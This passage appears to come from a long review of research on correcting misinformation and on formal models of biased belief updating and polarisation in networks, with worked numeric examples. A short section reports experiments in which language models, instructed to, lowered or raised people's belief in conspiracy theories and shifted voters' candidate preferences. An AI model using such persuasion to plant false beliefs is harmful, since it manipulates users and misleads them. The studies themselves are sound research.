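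If people follow their group, the group might also steer them away from false stories. Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Misleading count* with three experiments, two in the United States with 1,709 people and one in Britain with 804. Participants said how likely they were to share invented posts in which leaders of their own party made inaccurate claims. Some posts showed, beside the number of likes, how many users had tagged them as misleading. Half of the participants read that these users supported the same party as they did, and the other half read that the users could be anyone.

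| What the researchers added to the post | Fall in the number of people likely to share it |
|---|---|
| Count of fellow partisans who called it misleading | 25% |
| Count of users in general who called it misleading | 12% |
| Official Twitter tag that blocks sharing (Britain only) | 34% |
| Question asking whether the post is accurate (United States only) | 5% |

The figures for the two counts combine all three experiments and come from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. The accuracy question is the kind of remedy that follows from the inattention account, and its 5% could be due to chance.

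In the American experiments the count worked better when it came from fellow partisans, but in Britain it worked about equally well whoever supplied it. Pretus and colleagues think this is because British voters are less polarised, which would fit the identity account, but one British experiment can't establish that.

Other results also suggested that loyalty helped. In the first experiment the count worked better on divisive subjects such as immigration than on infrastructure, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. It also worked no less well on people who felt at one with their party or its leader. Trust is a possible explanation here too, since Democrats who call a Democratic senator's post misleading are criticising their own side, which may make them more credible. But trust doesn't easily explain the British result, because Labour voters' doubts about a Labour politician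 should be just as credible.

All of the posts were inaccurate, so the experiments can't show whether the count made people more discerning or only more cautious. Gawronski and colleagues found that people can share less without getting much better at choosing what to share. The experiments also used made-up counts. On a real platform, people would have to be willing to tag their own side's posts, though a count only a fifth of the number of likes was enough to discourage Americans from sharing when it came from their own party.

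### Motives that have nothing to do with party

Motives other than party loyalty may also make people resist corrections. In an experiment reported in *Misinformation and the Justification of Socially Undesirable Preferences* (Flynn and Krupnikov, 2018), the motive worked against party loyalty. The researchers gave 1,031 American adults a news story in which a legislator had used his committee seat to win a tax break for a donor. Some participants also read that, according to the legislative records, another member had arranged the tax break and the company had never given the accused legislator any money. The researchers varied the legislator's party and, by changing the photograph, his race.

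Flynn and Krupnikov looked separately at the third of participants with the most negative attitudes to black people. The table shows how much more favourably these participants rated the legislator, on a seven-point scale, if they had read the correction:

| Legislator | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| White, own party | 1.35 |
| Black, own party | 0.17 |
| White, other party | 0.77 |
| Black, other party | 1.07 |

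The correction made no detectable difference for the black politician of these participants' own party, although party loyalty should make people glad to learn that one of their own politicians is innocent. Flynn and Krupnikov argue that these participants didn't want to support him and didn't want to seem racist, even to themselves, so they needed the scandal as a respectable reason not to support him. They didn't need it against a politician from the other party, because they could oppose him for his politics. Among the other participants, corrections helped black and white politicians of their own party about equally.

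The explanation is ingenious, but the study measured how much people liked the politician, not whether they believed the accusation. They may have accepted that he was innocent and felt no warmer towards him. Before any correction, prejudiced participants also rated the black politician of their own party slightly higher than the white one, which is odd because the scandal should have hurt him more if they had been looking for an excuse to reject him. The study also had only 333 participants across eight versions of the story, or about 40 for each.

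Vidigal and Jerit (2022), in *Issue Importance and the Correction of Misinformation*, studied corrections of misinformation about the safety of genetically modified food, a subject on which American parties don't disagree. Participants read a news story that repeated common false beliefs, such as that the food is less nutritious, and then a correction citing the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Some answered questions before they saw the correction and others afterwards.

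In their survey of 2,347 people, the correction moved the average rating of the nutrition claim from 49 to 35 (out of 100, where 100 is completely wrong) among people who didn't consider the subject especially important, but only from 49 to 42 among those who did. A larger survey had found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be chance. In a third survey, the researchers tried to make people care by telling them that the subject affected everyone's food and asking them to write about its importance. The correction again worked somewhat less well on those people, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.07 for all the measures together).

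Vidigal and Jerit also tried to make the subject partisan. In the second survey, some versions of the story included a liberal or conservative argument against the food and a picture of a protester's sign with the word "Democrats" or "Republicans" on it. Democrats and Republicans accepted the correction just as readily as when the story mentioned no politics. This suggests that putting a party label on a claim isn't enough to make people defend it. However, one paragraph and a photograph can't make a subject as partisan as decades of argument have made gun control, so this is weak evidence about entrenched disputes.

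People who care about the food they eat may be defending something, as Vidigal and Jerit think. They may also have read more about the subject or trust official bodies less, and either would mean that a single message from such a body should have less effect on them. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but none of them depends on party loyalty.

### Making unwelcome facts easier to bear

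One way to ease the threat is **self-affirmation**, in which people recall something that makes them feel good about themselves, such as a value they live by. In theory, a person who feels secure can more easily accept that her side was wrong. Cohen and his colleagues (2007) argued that self-affirmation makes people more open to information that conflicts with an identity they have in mind. Nyhan explains in *New research on political misperceptions* that he and Reifler applied the idea to false political beliefs to find out whether people resist facts because the facts threaten their worldview or their sense of themselves.

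Early results on self-affirmation were encouraging, but later ones were not. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, brought together studies by separate research teams that used different versions of the exercise and measured outcomes ranging from factual beliefs to dislike of the other party. Self-affirmation had little effect on any of these outcomes. Gawronski and colleagues likewise found that writing about an important value made no difference to partisan bias.

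*Motivated political reasoning* (2025), by Filip Kiil of the Copenhagen Business School, also examines the assumption, common among political scientists, that people reject unwelcome facts to escape the discomfort of being wrong. If so, people who can tolerate unpleasant feelings should reject fewer unwelcome facts, while people who habitually reinterpret situations to feel better, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal, should reject more.

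Kiil tested this in three surveys of 4,186 Danes about immigration. In the first, people's belief in politicians' claims was 31 points out of 100 higher when the claims were congenial than when they were uncongenial. The gap was no smaller among people who said they usually accept their feelings. In the second, every claim was true and came with a graph from Denmark's national statistics office, so participants had less reason to distrust the source. Half of them heard a three-and-a-half-minute recording that taught them to notice an unpleasant sensation and stop struggling against it. The recording made them slightly more accepting of their feelings, but no more willing to believe the facts.

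One result in the second survey fit the theory: people who most habitually accepted their feelings believed uncongenial facts about 12 points more than those who did so least. But the third survey showed no sign that such people had a smaller partisan gap, whether the claims came from politicians or experts. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who tended to use reappraisal had a slightly narrower gap in that survey, although the theory predicted a wider one.

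These failures count against the idea that people reject facts to spare their own feelings. They are weaker evidence against Kahan's version of the identity account, in which people risk losing their friends' respect if they hold a heretical opinion. If Anna defended Trump over dinner, feeling good about herself or being at ease with her emotions wouldn't protect her from her friends' reaction. An endorsement from her own side might, which is perhaps why changing the messenger has worked better than easing the discomfort. But distrust of opponents would produce the same pattern.

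### Answering a person's own reasons

Most corrections are the same for everybody. The fact-checker doesn't know why Anna believes the court story, and may refute an argument she has never heard while ignoring the one that convinced her. A simpler explanation for stubborn beliefs, then, is that nobody has answered the believer's actual reasons.

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this idea, because many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy emotional or social needs. Stasielowicz pooled 56 samples with 27,996 people in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* and found that attempts to reduce such beliefs had a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Attempts that checked specific claims and matched their content to the belief could have effects above 0.3. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking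 strategies tend to work* that offering another explanation of the events also helped, as it often does in the warehouse fire experiments. But 82% of the studies were at high risk of bias, and few measured beliefs again later.

A language model can tailor a correction to each person. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried this with 2,190 Americans in their 2024 paper *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. The theories ranged from the assassination of John F. Kennedy to fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change their minds with evidence, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

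The conversations lowered belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, so somebody who had been 80% sure would end up about 64% sure. The effect had not faded two months later, whereas the fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues studied lost about half their effect within a week. The conversations also slightly weakened belief in other conspiracy theories, but did not reduce belief in real conspiracies. They worked even on people who said the theory was important to their identity.

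Researchers ran follow-up experiments to find out why. In 2025, Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the effect doesn't depend on people thinking that a machine is neutral. In *Just the facts*, also published in 2025, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations no longer reduced belief when the model was told to persuade people without using facts and evidence.

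The method can also spread false beliefs. In experiments that Costello and other colleagues released in 2026, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked to a model instructed to argue either for it or against it. The model raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. People seem to respond to what looks like good evidence, and they can't always tell when the evidence is bad.

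These results are hard to reconcile with a strong identity account, in which people who value a belief for social reasons give no weight to evidence against it. They are consistent with a weaker account, in which wanting to believe something makes people harder to persuade but enough good evidence still outweighs that desire. A conversation that addresses a person's own reasons may simply contain more such evidence than an ordinary fact-check.

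The conversations were also private, so participants could concede a point without risking their standing in their group. Many of the theories, such as those about Kennedy, don't divide Americans by party anyway. Researchers could test how much privacy matters by having some participants expect to tell their friends what they think afterward.

People have moved much less when the conversation was about party loyalty, at least in the United States. In a 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, AI models argued for a candidate before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters moved about four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and likely Harris voters moved about one and a half points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points. Preferences between candidates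 may hardly move even when factual beliefs do, as with Trump's supporters in Swire and colleagues' study. But the American figures are what one would expect if evidence has the least effect where loyalties are strongest, or where voters already know the most about the candidates.

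## How do formal models describe a biased reader?

Suppose Anna follows the court story for months, through news reports, friends' posts and the occasional fact-check, and ends up surer of it than she was at the start. She may have misread some of what she saw, read it correctly but settled on the conclusion she preferred, or reasoned well at every step, given whom she trusts. Researchers have built a mathematical model of each possibility, in which one person receives evidence, and the models predict different effects of a correction on her.

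### Misreading the evidence

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to evidence that she sometimes misreads. She begins by thinking a claim equally likely to be true or false, then receives independent reports, each of which points to the truth with a probability θ greater than a half. While her opinion is evenly balanced, she reads every report correctly. Once she leans one way, she still reads reports that agree with her correctly, but with probability q she misreads a report that disagrees and unknowingly counts it as support.

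Suppose that each report has a 0.6 chance of pointing to the truth (θ) and that a reader has a 0.5 chance of misreading a report that contradicts her belief (q). Anna leans towards believing the court story, which is false. Of every 100 reports, about 60 count against the story and 40 count for it. She reads the 40 correctly but misreads half of the 60 as support, so she sees about 70 reports for the story and 30 against. She therefore tends to grow more confident in the false story as she reads, even though most of the reports count against it.

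She drifts the wrong way whenever she reads fewer than half of all the reports as pointing to the truth:

θ × (1 − q) < 1/2, which is the same as q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When θ is 0.6, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or one in six, which matches the one Rabin and Schrag prove. If Anna misreads fewer than one in six unwelcome reports, she will eventually abandon the story and become certain of the truth. If she misreads more, she may never abandon it, and endless evidence may make her certain that it is true.

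With θ at 0.6 and q at 0.5, a person who starts with no opinion has a 34% chance of ending up certain of the falsehood. The chance is 72% for a person who starts out 60% sure of the falsehood and, by the same method, about 8% for a person who starts out 60% sure of the truth. Two people who receive evidence of the same quality can therefore end up with permanently different beliefs because of their initial hunches. Kahan's remark that a partly biased person approaches the truth more slowly holds only if the bias is mild enough.

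Better evidence helps a great deal:

| Chance that each report is right (θ) | Share of unwelcome reports she can misread and still be sure of recovering | Chance of ending certain of the falsehood, from an even start, if she misreads half |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 34% |
| 67% | 25% | 24% |
| 75% | 33% | 13% |
| 90% | 44% | 2% |

Worse evidence makes the person who starts out 60% sure of the falsehood more likely to end up certain of it. If reports are right only 55% of the time, the chance is 92%.

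Taking a report for its opposite is an extreme mistake, but Rabin and Schrag expect similar results if the person merely overlooks unwelcome reports. A simple calculation shows that the threshold for overlooking reports is exactly twice the threshold for misreading them, or one in three when θ is 0.6. Giving every unwelcome report half its proper weight has the same average effect as overlooking half of them. When Anna gave corrections half their force in the earlier example, she still changed her mind, only more slowly, because every message she read was a correction. In a mixed stream of 100 reports, the 60 against the story would count as only 30, and the 40 for it would outweigh them.

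The order of the reports matters too. Suppose Anna thinks she has read three reports for the story and then two against, and puts its chance of being true at 60%. The two reports against it must be real, because she never misreads a report as contradicting what she currently believes, but she may have misread either the second or the third report in its favour. Someone who knew her habit would put the chance at about 47%. If she thinks she read the two against first and then the three in favour, she still says 60%, but the right figure is about 66%, because she may have misread a supporting report while she doubted the story. In this model, long-standing believers tend to be too confident, and recent converts are not confident enough.

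Rabin and Schrag's best evidence is a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross. Seventy undergraduates watched a video of a nine-year-old girl playing in either a middle-class or a poor neighbourhood, and read a matching description of her parents. Half of each group then estimated her reading level. The other half did so after watching a second video, the same for both groups, in which she answered questions with mixed success. The two groups' estimates differed by about 0.4 of a school grade without the second video and by nearly a whole grade with it.

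This is cleaner evidence than the death penalty experiment, in which supporters and opponents may already have interpreted such studies differently. Darley and Gross's two groups were alike until the researchers gave them different first impressions, and the students had no obvious stake in how well the girl could read. Unbiased students might still have had reasons to interpret her mistakes differently, for example by attributing them to boredom if they thought she was richer.

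In an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, almost two thirds of participants made choices that fit a model in which people take unclear signals as confirmation of what they already think.

### Wanting a conclusion

In Rabin and Schrag's model, Anna has no wish for the story to be true. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models a person who does care what the answer is. She chooses the conclusion x with the highest total of

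log P(x | evidence) + v(x)

The first term increases with the probability of x given the evidence, and v(x) is how much she likes x. For someone who only wants to be right, v is the same for every conclusion, so it doesn't affect which one she reaches.

Little is mainly interested in how a wish about one thing distorts beliefs about another. Suppose Anna admires a Democratic senator, and a newspaper reports that he has abused his office. The report may be harsh because he behaved badly, because the paper is biased against him, or because of chance, such as an unreliable informant. Before reading it, she rated both the senator's conduct and the paper's bias at 0, meaning average. She was equally unsure about the senator, the paper and chance, with a variance of 1 for each. The report is 3 points worse than she expected.

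An unbiased reader attributes 1 of the 3 points to each of the three explanations. Anna's wish to think well of the senator has a strength of 1.5 per point on the scale. In Little's formulas, her opinion of him shifts by this strength times the variance of her belief about him after reading, 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Her estimate of the paper's bias shifts by the same strength times the covariance between the two beliefs, 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

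| Reader | Opinion of the senator | Paper's bias against him | Put down to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Anna, if she is certain the paper is fair | −0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |

Anna's opinion of the senator hasn't changed. She doesn't care about the newspaper, but if the senator is innocent, a biased paper is one of the more likely explanations for the report. If she were certain the paper was fair, she would have to think somewhat worse of him.

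The next time the paper corrects a false story, Anna will give the correction less weight because she now thinks the paper is biased. A researcher who measured her trust in the paper just before the correction would conclude that she had an honest reason for doubt. Little makes this point, which anticipates his later result that every biased reader has an unbiased double.

In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes that wishes affect belief at a later stage. In his model, people unconsciously use Bayes' rule to work out how probable a claim is, then choose whether to believe it as they would choose a bet. He compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward for being right is infinite.

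Suppose that after two corrections Anna unconsciously gives the court story a 20% chance of being true. In Rigoli's examples, a correct belief is often worth 5 and a mistaken one 2. With those values:

Believing the story: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6

Rejecting the story: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

She rejects the claim. But if believing it also wins her friends' approval, worth 2 whether or not the claim is true, the first total rises to 4.6 and she believes it. Rigoli measures confidence by the gap between the totals. Here the gap is 0.2, so she believes the claim only weakly, and a third correction would change her mind. If her friends' approval were worth more than 3, no number of corrections would be enough, because 3 is the most she can gain by being right.

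In Little's example, by contrast, the wish has less effect on belief as evidence about the senator accumulates, because the variance shrinks. Rigoli assumes that the value of a reward levels off, which limits its effect on belief. Without that assumption, a large enough payment in his model could make somebody believe that Vladimir Putin was president of the United States.

Rigoli's model is closer to identity-protective cognition than to wishful thinking. Anna would love to see Trump removed, but her belief in the story doesn't affect whether a court removes him, so that pleasure adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. Only the rewards and penalties for holding the belief matter, such as what her friends think of her. Rigoli cites reviews that found mixed evidence on whether people overestimate the chance of things they hope for. There is better evidence, though less of it,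 that they overestimate a danger when underestimating it would be harmful.

He explains the backfire effect similarly. If Paul detests a politician, agreeing with her lowers his utility. If she says a story is false, he may then believe it more, even if her statement doesn't change how probable he unconsciously thinks it is.

### Distrust without bias

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that a backfire effect is possible in models without motives, though Rigoli later wrote that it is inconceivable in them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so from the same board Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

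If two people follow Bayes' rule and agree on how likely the evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, they must update their beliefs in the same direction. They can update in opposite directions only if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about it. With a correction, the obvious candidate is the honesty of whoever issues it.

Suppose Anna and Paul read on a fact-checking site that the court story is false. They agree that an honest site would have an 80% chance of publishing such a correction if the story were false and a 20% chance if it were true. They also agree that these chances would be reversed for a dishonest site, which covers up for the powerful. But Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that the site is honest, and Paul thinks there is a 90% chance.

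For Anna, the chance of seeing this correction is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 62%, if the story is true, and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, if it is false. The correction is therefore evidence for the story, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6:1, and it raises her odds that the story is true from 4:1 to about 6.5:1.

| | Anna | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the story is true, before the correction | 80% | 20% |
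| Chance the story is true, after the correction | 87% | 8% |
| Chance the site is honest, before the correction | 30% | 90% |
| Chance the site is honest, after the correction | 17% | 95% |

They have moved further apart on both questions without any bias. Anna's shift, though, depends on her thinking that a dishonest site's denials are a sign that a story is true. If she thought that such a site issued denials 80% of the time whether or not the story was true, the correction would still count slightly against the story, and her belief in it would fall from 80% to about 76%. Doubting a source's honesty without also thinking this only weakens its corrections.

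Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, fitted a model of this kind to data on climate change. Some people moved away from the scientific consensus after reading about it, which Cook and Lewandowsky attributed to active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of American conservatives.

The same reasoning can explain why people's views hardened in the death penalty experiment. In Jern and colleagues' version, Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime and 80% likely that most experts disagree with her. Studies usually reach the correct result if the experts are right, but if they are wrong, their prejudices make either result equally likely. One study on each side therefore suggests that the experts are wrong, and Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob, whose opinions are the reverse of hers, goes from 20% to 12%. Jern and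 colleagues don't claim that the original participants thought this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

They then tested whether people's beliefs diverge when Bayes' rule requires it. Their 417 participants judged which of two types of disease a patient had. Each type had two varieties, and a chart showed how common each variety was. Participants then saw two contradictory test results, one indicating the most common variety and the other indicating the rarest, which belonged to the other type. A good reasoner dismisses the rare result as a probable error and becomes more confident in the common type. With the opposite chart, the same two results should make her more confident in the other type.

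When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants became surer of their first answer, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests identified only the type. When participants saw the same contradictory results but were not asked that question, the most common response was to become less sure. Jern and colleagues describe this as "qualified support".

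Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the task with 314 Americans. Again, a larger share of people became more certain than in the control group (45% against 31%), but the average change in certainty did not differ between the groups. On average, people moved apart less than Bayes' rule required. They behaved most like a model that can consider only two possible diseases at a time.

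Gelpí and colleagues then gave 1,206 people similar puzzles, such as what was making a lake acidic. Half were told that one type of cause would mean a 5% rise in their taxes. The tax made no detectable difference to how people responded to the test results, and the models that left out motives fitted best. But the lake was imaginary, and nobody would really pay the tax. Even in the story, the tax would presumably depend on the official finding rather than any one person's opinion, and in that case Rigoli's model wouldn't clearly predict an effect.

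Before they saw the tests, liberals and moderates were more inclined than conservatives to think that human activity had caused the acidity.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out a limit on all explanations of this kind. Under the usual Bayesian assumptions, people can move apart, but they can't rationally do so in a way that they could have predicted, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. (Dorst himself rejects those assumptions and thinks that predictable polarisation can be rational.)

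Anna's case shows why. Before she visits the site, she should think there is a 57% chance that it has published a correction. If it has, her confidence in the story rises to 87%. If it hasn't, her confidence falls to 71%, because the lack of a correction is evidence against the story. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 80%, which is where she started. If she knew beforehand that the visit would make her more confident, she should already have been more confident.

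### Which experiments could tell the models apart?

It matters in practice which model is right, because wishful thinking, distrust and misreading call for different remedies. If the problem is misreading, the remedy is a plain correction that reaches Anna early.

Most correction experiments tell people flatly that a claim is false, which leaves little to misread. The misreading model therefore fits the finding that such corrections often work about equally well on both sides. But those experiments don't test the model well, because misreading should show up mainly when the evidence is vague or mixed.

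One way to test for misreading is to change the order of the evidence. Suppose people with no opinion read one report for a claim and one against it, in random order, with θ at 0.6 and q at 0.5. Those who read the favourable report first would end up about 60% sure of the claim on average, and those who read it second about 40% sure. Unbiased readers would end up at 50% either way. Little and Nunnari's experiment on state ballot proposals was similar, since a party's endorsement could have given people a first leaning, and they detected no effect of order. This is evidence against misreading on that scale, at least on fairly neutral subjects.

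Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning predict opposite responses to welcome surprises. Suppose someone expects her candidate to lose, then sees a poll that puts him ahead. In Rabin and Schrag's model she would tend to misread the poll, but if she believes what she wants to be true, she would readily accept it. Little cites a 2017 study of presidential polling by Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, which found that people revised their beliefs heavily when news was welcome but contradicted their expectations. Thaler's evidence, from messages that would teach an unbiased person nothing, also points to wishful thinking.

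Wanting and distrust are harder to separate, because people usually distrust the sources they dislike. Rigoli predicts that a backfire will be stronger the more a person dislikes the messenger, and that the messenger's reliability will make no difference. If distrust causes backfires, a detested expert with an excellent record should still persuade people. Researchers could test this by varying dislike and reliability separately. Lee and colleagues came close with two invented partisan fact-checkers, neither of which produced a backfire, but participants had not had time to develop a dislike of them.

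Researchers could also record what people believe when a fact-checking site publishes no correction. If Anna becomes surer of the story both when the site denies it and when the site publishes nothing about it, distrust of the site can't explain both changes.

None of these tests would show where a person's distrust came from, and in Little's model it may come from an earlier wish. To find out, researchers would have to observe the distrust as it forms. They could randomly assign people to teams, as Hubeny and colleagues did with Spain and Greece, and give everyone the same article criticizing Spain from a newspaper they had never heard of. Unbiased readers on each team should lose about the same amount of trust in the newspaper. If Team Spain lost more, the difference would have come from wanting Spain to look good.

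## What happens to true and false beliefs when biased people form a network?

The models in the last section each had one reader and a supply of evidence. But much of what Anna hears about the court story is other people's opinions, and those people hear hers. Opinion dynamics models describe mathematically how linked people repeatedly revise their opinions in response to one another. Researchers can use them to study whether a bias does more or less harm in a group than in a single reader.

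### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest well-known model in 1974. Everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1, such as how far they believe the court story. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions:

new opinion = (w × x + s) / (w + d)

Here x is a person's current opinion and w is the weight she gives it. The sum of her neighbours' opinions, each multiplied by the weight she gives that neighbour, is s, and the total of the neighbours' weights is d. Suppose Anna is at 0.8 and has two neighbours, a friend at 0.8 and Paul at 0.2. If she gives all three opinions a weight of 1, her new opinion is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.6.

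In a connected network, people who keep averaging their own and their friends' opinions normally end up agreeing. **Homophily**, the tendency of similar people to be linked, delays the agreement but doesn't prevent it. If two equal camps start with opinions of 0.8 and 0.2, and people have three quarters of their friends in their own camp and give their own previous opinion no weight, the gap between the camps halves every round. If 99% of their friends were in their own camp, the gap would still shrink by 2% a round.

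Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, proved that total disagreement in a network never rises when people average their opinions with their neighbours'. They measured disagreement by squaring the difference between the opinions at either end of each link, multiplying by the link's weight and adding up the results. The proof holds for a network of any shape, even if some people never change their minds. So if people only average, living among the like-minded can preserve a disagreement for a long time but can't widen it, which counts against the common idea that echo chambers are enough to drive people apart.

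The opinion everyone ends up with need not be accurate. It is an average of their starting opinions, with more weight on people who have more links. Suppose Anna has nine friends who are linked only to her, and everyone gives equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. Her starting opinion then makes up 36% of the final consensus, and each friend's makes up 7%. If she starts out certain of the court story (1) and her friends start at 0.1, they all end up at 0.42.

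### Ignoring people who differ too much

In 2002 Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a "bounded confidence" model, in which people average only the opinions within a set distance of their own. If Anna's limit is 0.3, she ignores Paul, who is 0.6 away, and stays at 0.8. If her limit is 0.7, she counts him and moves to 0.6.

When people are influenced only by opinions within a small limit of their own, a group can split into clusters that no longer influence each other. Hernandez, Deffuant and Gandica (2025), in *Bounded confidence dynamics generates opinion cascades on growing scale-free networks*, describe a version of this model in which people meet in pairs and their opinions move closer together if they are within the limit. When anyone can meet anyone and the starting opinions are evenly spread, the number of clusters is roughly 1 divided by twice the limit, rounded down, so a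 limit of 0.25 produces two clusters and a limit of 0.1 produces five.

In simulations of a growing network, newcomers preferred to link to people who were popular or had similar opinions. Small clusters formed just out of reach of the main group, survived for a while and then suddenly merged with it. The mergers began when newcomers with links to both groups drew them towards each other. In one set of 10,000 simulations with a limit of 0.3, the main group had 225 people with opinions at 0.5 and the small one had 25 people at 0.83. The small group joined the main one quickly when newcomers had a moderate preference for similar people, and much more slowly when that preference was twice as strong.

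The larger group in this model is not necessarily right. The process would absorb a fringe that believed the court story, but also the first few people to notice that the story was false.

Bias can also cut people off from each other without a fixed limit. In *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020), people give less weight to others' beliefs and more to their own as their bias grows. Above a level of bias that depends on the network and people's initial beliefs, some of them become isolated and the group can't reach a consensus.

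Bounded confidence can explain why people's opinions stay apart, but it can't make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person at the start, because an average always falls within the range of the numbers averaged.

### Giving more weight to agreement

Dandekar and colleagues wanted a model in which opinions could harden, as Lord, Ross and Lepper reported after their death penalty experiment. They called the bias "biased assimilation" and added it to DeGroot's formula:

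new opinion = (w × x + xᵇ × s) / (w + xᵇ × s + (1 − x)ᵇ × (d − s))

Here s is the support for the story among a person's neighbours, and d − s is the support for the opposite view. She multiplies the first by xᵇ and the second by (1 − x)ᵇ, so if she leans towards the story, she gives more weight to support for it. The number b is the strength of her bias. When b is 0, both multipliers are 1 and the formula is DeGroot's. With the same two neighbours as before, s is 1 and d − s is also 1, and Anna's opinion changes like this:

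| Bias (b) | Multiplier for support | Multiplier for opposition | Calculation | Anna's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 / 3 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 / 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.44 / 1.68 | 0.86 |

In the last row, Anna ends up more convinced than anyone she has listened to.

Dandekar and colleagues also found that if Anna keeps listening to the same unchanging mix of views and b is above 1, there is a tipping point. She becomes certain that the story is true if she starts above it, and certain that the story is false if she starts below it. When b is 2, the tipping point is 1 minus the share of support around her. If 30% of what she hears supports the story, the tipping point is 0.7, so Anna, who starts at 0.8, becomes certain of it even though most of what she hears is against it. If only 15% supported the story, the tipping point would be 0.85 and she would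 eventually reject it.

When b, the strength of the bias, is below 1, a person eventually adopts an exaggerated version of the opinion around her, whatever she believed at first. If b is 0.5 and support around her is 30%, her own opinion settles at 0.16. A mild bias of this kind therefore helps or hurts her depending on whether the people around her are mostly right or mostly wrong.

### Two camps

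In a network, the surroundings change too, because everyone is updating at once. Dandekar and colleagues analysed two equal camps with mirror-image opinions, in which people give no separate weight to their own previous opinion. Homophily, h, is the number of links a person has within her camp divided by the number she has to the other camp. The outcome depends on h and b:

- if b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone ends up at 0.5
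- if b is between 2/(h + 1) and 1, the camps settle at two different opinions and stay there
- if b is 1 or more, one camp goes to 1 and the other to 0

The quantity 2/(h + 1) is twice the share of a person's friends who are in the other camp. If 40% of her friends are in the other camp, disagreement lasts only if b is at least 0.8. If 10% are, 0.2 is enough.

The next table shows opinion over time in Anna's camp, starting at 0.8, when three quarters of each person's friends are in their own camp. Here h is 3 and 2/(h + 1) is 0.5. The other camp's opinions start at 0.2 and mirror these.

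| Bias (b) | After one round | After four rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1 |

Homophily therefore matters most when bias is moderate, where it determines whether a disagreement lasts. Without bias, homophily only slows agreement, and with a bias of 1 or more, even slight homophily polarises the camps. Assuming mirror-image camps is a strong simplification, but Dandekar and colleagues show that a bias of 1 or more still polarises camps with mixed opinions if they start far enough apart.

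A "bias" of 1 is a strange thing to call a bias, however. With b at 1 and no separate self-weight, the formula becomes

new odds = old odds × s / (d − s)

which is Bayes' rule, with the balance of her friends' opinions as the likelihood ratio. Anna gives her prior exactly its proper weight. Her mistake is to treat her friends' opinions as fresh evidence in every round, although her friends have mostly been listening to her and to each other. In the last row of the table, her camp goes from 80% to 99% sure in four rounds without anybody learning anything new about the court. DeGroot's "unbiased" person, by contrast, throws her own prior away every round if she gives it no weight. So a polarised network isn't evidence that anyone in it wants to believe something. Its members may just be counting the same opinions many times.

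Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape*, modelled people who try to judge whether a harmful event will happen and who treat their contacts' messages as evidence, although the messages only reflect what the senders already think. Confirmation bias makes them respond less to unwelcome messages. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.8 to an optimistic forecast, in which the event has a 10% chance, and 0.2 to a pessimistic one, in which it has a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, a message that the event will happen should cut the weight on the optimistic forecast to 0.31. With the bias at full strength, the weight falls only to 0.70.

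In simulations, networks of biased people usually reached a consensus, but they polarised when the bias was strong. A lobbyist with a large enough budget for messages could persuade the whole network to accept one forecast, whether or not it was right. Two opposing lobbyists could keep opinions swinging back and forth.

### Feeds and messengers

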